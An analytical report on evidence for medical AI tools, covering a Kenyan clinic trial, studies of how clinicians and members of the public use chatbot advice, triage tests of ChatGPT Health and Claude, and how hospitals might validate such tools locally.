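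Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The adjusted result favours the tool and the raw one doesn't, probably because the AI and control groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while Pipeline contributed 90 and 585. If one clinic has sicker patients than another, the raw totals partly reflect differences between the clinics.

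AI Consult may still be useful despite the trial's result. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, a very ambitious target, and their best estimate of the effect was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. A trial would need roughly 35,000 patients to detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% reliably, by the usual formula with their allowances for clustering and dropout. They decided against extending this one, partly because detecting differences in rare events such as deaths could take more than 100,000 patients.

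The notes again improved in the trial. Reviewers were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the AI group's records. Correct antibiotic use and the treatment of high blood pressure did not clearly differ between the groups. Spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents per patient, more than the four cents it cost to run the model.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that the tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18, but only one patient in 50 had a treatment failure. Most of the prevented errors therefore would not have caused a failure within two weeks. Many primary care patients recover even when the diagnosis is wrong, and others have illnesses, such as high blood pressure, in which a mistake causes harm over years. A two-week trial misses that harm, but it shows that a reduction in errors, even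 one that physicians measured in real visits, doesn't establish that patients benefit.

Korom and colleagues also used AI models to rate the same kind of notes. Treatment errors were 22% lower when rated by GPT-4.1, the model that grades HealthBench, and 13% lower when rated by physicians. A hospital that relied on a model to evaluate its new tool might therefore overestimate the benefit.

### What clinicians do with the advice

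Anthropic, like most developers of medical AI, advises customers to keep a person in charge of the AI's work. How much protection this gives depends on how well people can tell good advice from bad, and Penda's records are unusually informative about that.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined the first version of AI Consult, which clinicians had to open by pressing a button. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 2024. The advice followed local guidelines in 99% of them, but in 115 (7.8%) it included something the panel judged potentially harmful, most often an unsuitable drug. Clinicians adopted the potentially harmful advice fully or partly in 67 of those 115 cases (58%).

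The tool still did more good than harm by this measure, because it reduced a risk in the clinician's own notes in 118 records. Two-thirds of the harmful recommendations were minor, and follow-up found no patients harmed by them.

In an earlier safety check, Penda's quality team rated 100 responses from the same version and found none unsafe. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, the chance of finding none in 100 would be about one in 3,000. Luck can't plausibly explain the difference, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards. Customers' own reports on Claude have the same weakness, since the people who chose a product often judge it themselves.

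Clinicians ignored good advice more often than the model gave bad advice. In the randomised trial, a panel reviewed 1,000 of the second version's red warnings and rated 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed only 195 in full and disregarded 232. The panel judged the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases, and at least 634 of these involved safe advice, because only 82 warnings were rated lower. Even a perfect model could have improved at most those 82 warnings, so Penda would gain much more by finding out why clinicians disregard the good ones.

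#### Why the design of an alert matters

Clinicians at Penda used the first version in only about 60% of visits, so the team made the second version run by itself in the background. At first they considered checking the notes when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan to the patient and didn't want to take it back. So the final version checks each part of the notes as soon as the clinician moves on to the next.

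Too many warnings were as bad as late ones. During testing, acknowledging one red warning could trigger another about a section the clinician was still writing. The model also raised red warnings about real gaps in the patient's history that nobody in a busy clinic had time to fill. Penda relaxed the threshold for these gaps but kept red warnings for missing vital signs.

The need for speed also limited the choice of model. Korom and colleagues explain that a reasoning model might have given better answers on hard cases but would have responded too slowly to be useful. Elation had the same concern about its 26-second wait. Anthropic ran its benchmarks with a large reasoning budget, so a clinic that needs answers in seconds can't assume the model will perform as well there.

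#### Local knowledge

Some of AI Consult's mistakes came from a lack of context about Kenya or Penda, and an American benchmark would not reveal them. It interpreted "FGC" in a note as "female genital circumcision", when the clinician meant "fair general condition". It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

MedAgentBench avoids such errors by giving the agent Stanford's codes and dosing rules in the prompt. A hospital that installs Claude has to supply its own codes and rules and keep them up to date. If it does this badly, the model will perform worse than it did on the benchmark.

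### When patients ask the questions

Anthropic and OpenAI both let members of the public connect their health records to a chatbot, with no clinician involved. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do with a chatbot's help. They gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked what care the patient needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants also had to name the conditions they were worried about. Some could consult one of three chatbots, and a control group could use whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or the National Health Service website.

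The models did well when the researchers gave them the full scenario. They did worse in conversation:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned one when talking to a participant | Chose the right level of care when tested alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The participants' own answers were even worse. In every chatbot group, fewer than 34.5% named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% chose the right level of care. The control group chose the right level of care about as often and was significantly better at naming relevant conditions.

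The first loss came from incomplete input. Bean and colleagues examined 30 of the conversations and found that in 16, the first message left out important facts. People don't know which symptoms matter, which is why doctors ask questions. The second loss came when participants chose among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and participants were not good at picking the right ones.

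Small differences in wording could also change the advice completely. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

These results are from 2024, and all three models are now badly out of date. Newer models have more knowledge, and their questions may be better. But the old models already had enough knowledge to name a relevant condition more than 90% of the time when they were given all the facts. Gathering information was still a weak point for most leading models in InclusionMed's tests of November 2026. The participants were also imagining an illness. A person who is really ill can notice new symptoms and answer questions about them, though fear or pain could make the conversation harder.

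Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted the result. On exam questions about the same conditions, the models sometimes scored above 80% where people using them scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with a model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, but how well they did on a scenario was unrelated to how well real people did. This is a serious problem for benchmarks that use simulated patients, such as CHI-Bench.

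### Triage advice from ChatGPT Health

Outside researchers tested ChatGPT Health within weeks of its launch. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 case descriptions and varied details such as the patient's race and sex to produce 960 prompts. ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department immediately.

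ChatGPT Health chose a less urgent option in 33 of 64 responses about emergencies (51.6%), a figure that attracted a lot of press coverage. All 64 responses came from four descriptions of two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke, ChatGPT Health made no such error. The result shows a weakness with emergencies that develop gradually, but it doesn't mean that the product misses half of all emergencies.

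Two other findings are worrying for a product that patients use alone. When the prompt included a friend or relative who played down the symptoms, ChatGPT Health changed its advice more often in borderline cases (13.3% of the time, compared with 3.3%). When a 27-year-old described thoughts of taking pills, a crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 responses, but it appeared in none of the 16 when the prompt also contained normal blood test results, which are irrelevant to the danger.

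In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) object that the test resembles an exam, because the prompt required a single-letter answer and barred the model from asking questions. They ran the same 60 cases on six other models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and varied the format. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself because it wasn't available in Australia.

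| Format | Correct, all six models | Correct, Claude Opus 4.6 | Emergencies given a less urgent option, all six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer by letter | 81.8% | 85.8% | 17% |
| Patient's own style, answer by letter | 84.4% | 85.0% | 21% |
| Patient's own style, free answer | 78.7% | 76.7% | 50% |

The most natural format gave the worst result, though a critic of exam-style tests might expect the opposite. But every one of those "less urgent" free answers told the patient to see a doctor the same day. The four-point scale has no such option, so the graders counted these answers as 24 to 48 hours. Same-day care might be safe for a mild asthma attack, but not for someone who has used an inhaler four times without relief, as in the test case.

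Fraile Navarro and colleagues make a good case that the 51.6% depends heavily on the format, but they don't show that the underlying problem is minor, and some of their data suggest that Claude shares it. They gave Opus 4.6, without extended thinking, 32 of the original emergency prompts that contained symptoms but no test results. It recommended the emergency department 16 times. Ramaswamy and colleagues' figures imply that ChatGPT Health did so 17 times on the same prompts. GPT-5.2 did so all 32 times.

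Users can't rely on the model's stated confidence to warn them of errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated 23 psychiatric emergencies as less urgent than they were, each time with high confidence. Almost all of their correct answers also came with high confidence. Some of Bean and colleagues' participants trusted a chatbot because it seemed confident, but these results suggest that is a poor reason to trust one.

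### Strong results on simulated cases

Some studies report much larger benefits, but they used written cases. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 medical students, those who could use a language model made the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those who could not. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and 0%.

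Microsoft's MAI-DxO goes further by asking questions and ordering tests before diagnosing. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), MAI-DxO was right in 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while generalist physicians with reference materials were right in 36%. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right in 80% and the physicians in 47%.

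These results make it hard to argue that current AI lacks the knowledge to diagnose difficult diseases. The Oxford and Penda results matter because, in a simulation, the system gets a reliable answer to each question it asks, nobody leaves out a symptom from embarrassment, and the system never has to persuade a tired clinician to change a plan. The medical students did better with a model than without one, while Bean and colleagues' participants did no better or worse. One likely reason is that the students knew enough medicine to describe a case properly and recognise a sensible answer.

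### What a local validation would measure

None of these studies shows how Claude will perform with a particular hospital's records and staff. The hospital can find out by testing the whole product, including the prompt, connectors and reasoning setting it intends to use.

A sensible first stage is to run the product on recent cases without showing anyone the output. Physicians who had no part in choosing the product then rate its errors by how much harm they could do. If they find no harmful error in *n* cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. The limit is therefore about 3% after 100 cases without a harmful error, and it takes 3,000 such cases to lower it to 0.1%.

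The second stage has to include the clinicians. The hospital could insert known errors into a practice set and count how many the clinicians catch, or compare their decisions on the same cases with and without the tool. It should measure time savings from the record system's logs and include the time spent correcting drafts. An evaluation of a prior-authorization tool would also have to count wrong approvals and refusals, since an insurer could process requests faster by checking them less carefully.

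The next step is a comparison in live use. Randomly assigning clinicians to get the tool now or in a few months costs little and provides a proper control group. A single hospital will rarely have enough patients to detect a change in deaths, as the Penda trial shows, but it can measure errors, return visits and delays. Deans adds that a tool for patients can increase demand for appointments, so a health system should check whether people reach the right service and how long they wait, instead of only counting referrals.

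A small pilot in Utah shows how supervision can be loosened in stages. In October 2026, Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that an AI system from Nolla Health could prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after the fact until the 500th patient, and checks a weekly sample after that. By the rule above, even if none of the first 500 patients received a harmful prescription, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. That would be far too high for insulin, but it is probably acceptable for the short list of creams and gels the system can choose from.

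Deans reports that Anthropic's head of healthcare, Syed Mohiuddin, took a similar view at a conference in November 2026. He recommended using AI for paperwork now and expected the first autonomous tasks to be low-risk. Before an AI system acts on its own, he wants developers to check whether it has enough reliable information and how it responds to a user who is steering it toward a particular answer. Neither MedCalc-Bench nor MedAgentBench tests how a system responds to such steering.

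A hospital would also need to repeat at least the first stage whenever the model changes. On CHI-Bench, Claude Opus 4.7 did far worse than Opus 4.6 at reviewing requests for insurers, so an insurer that validated Opus 4.6 and then accepted an automatic upgrade could have ended up with a much worse tool.
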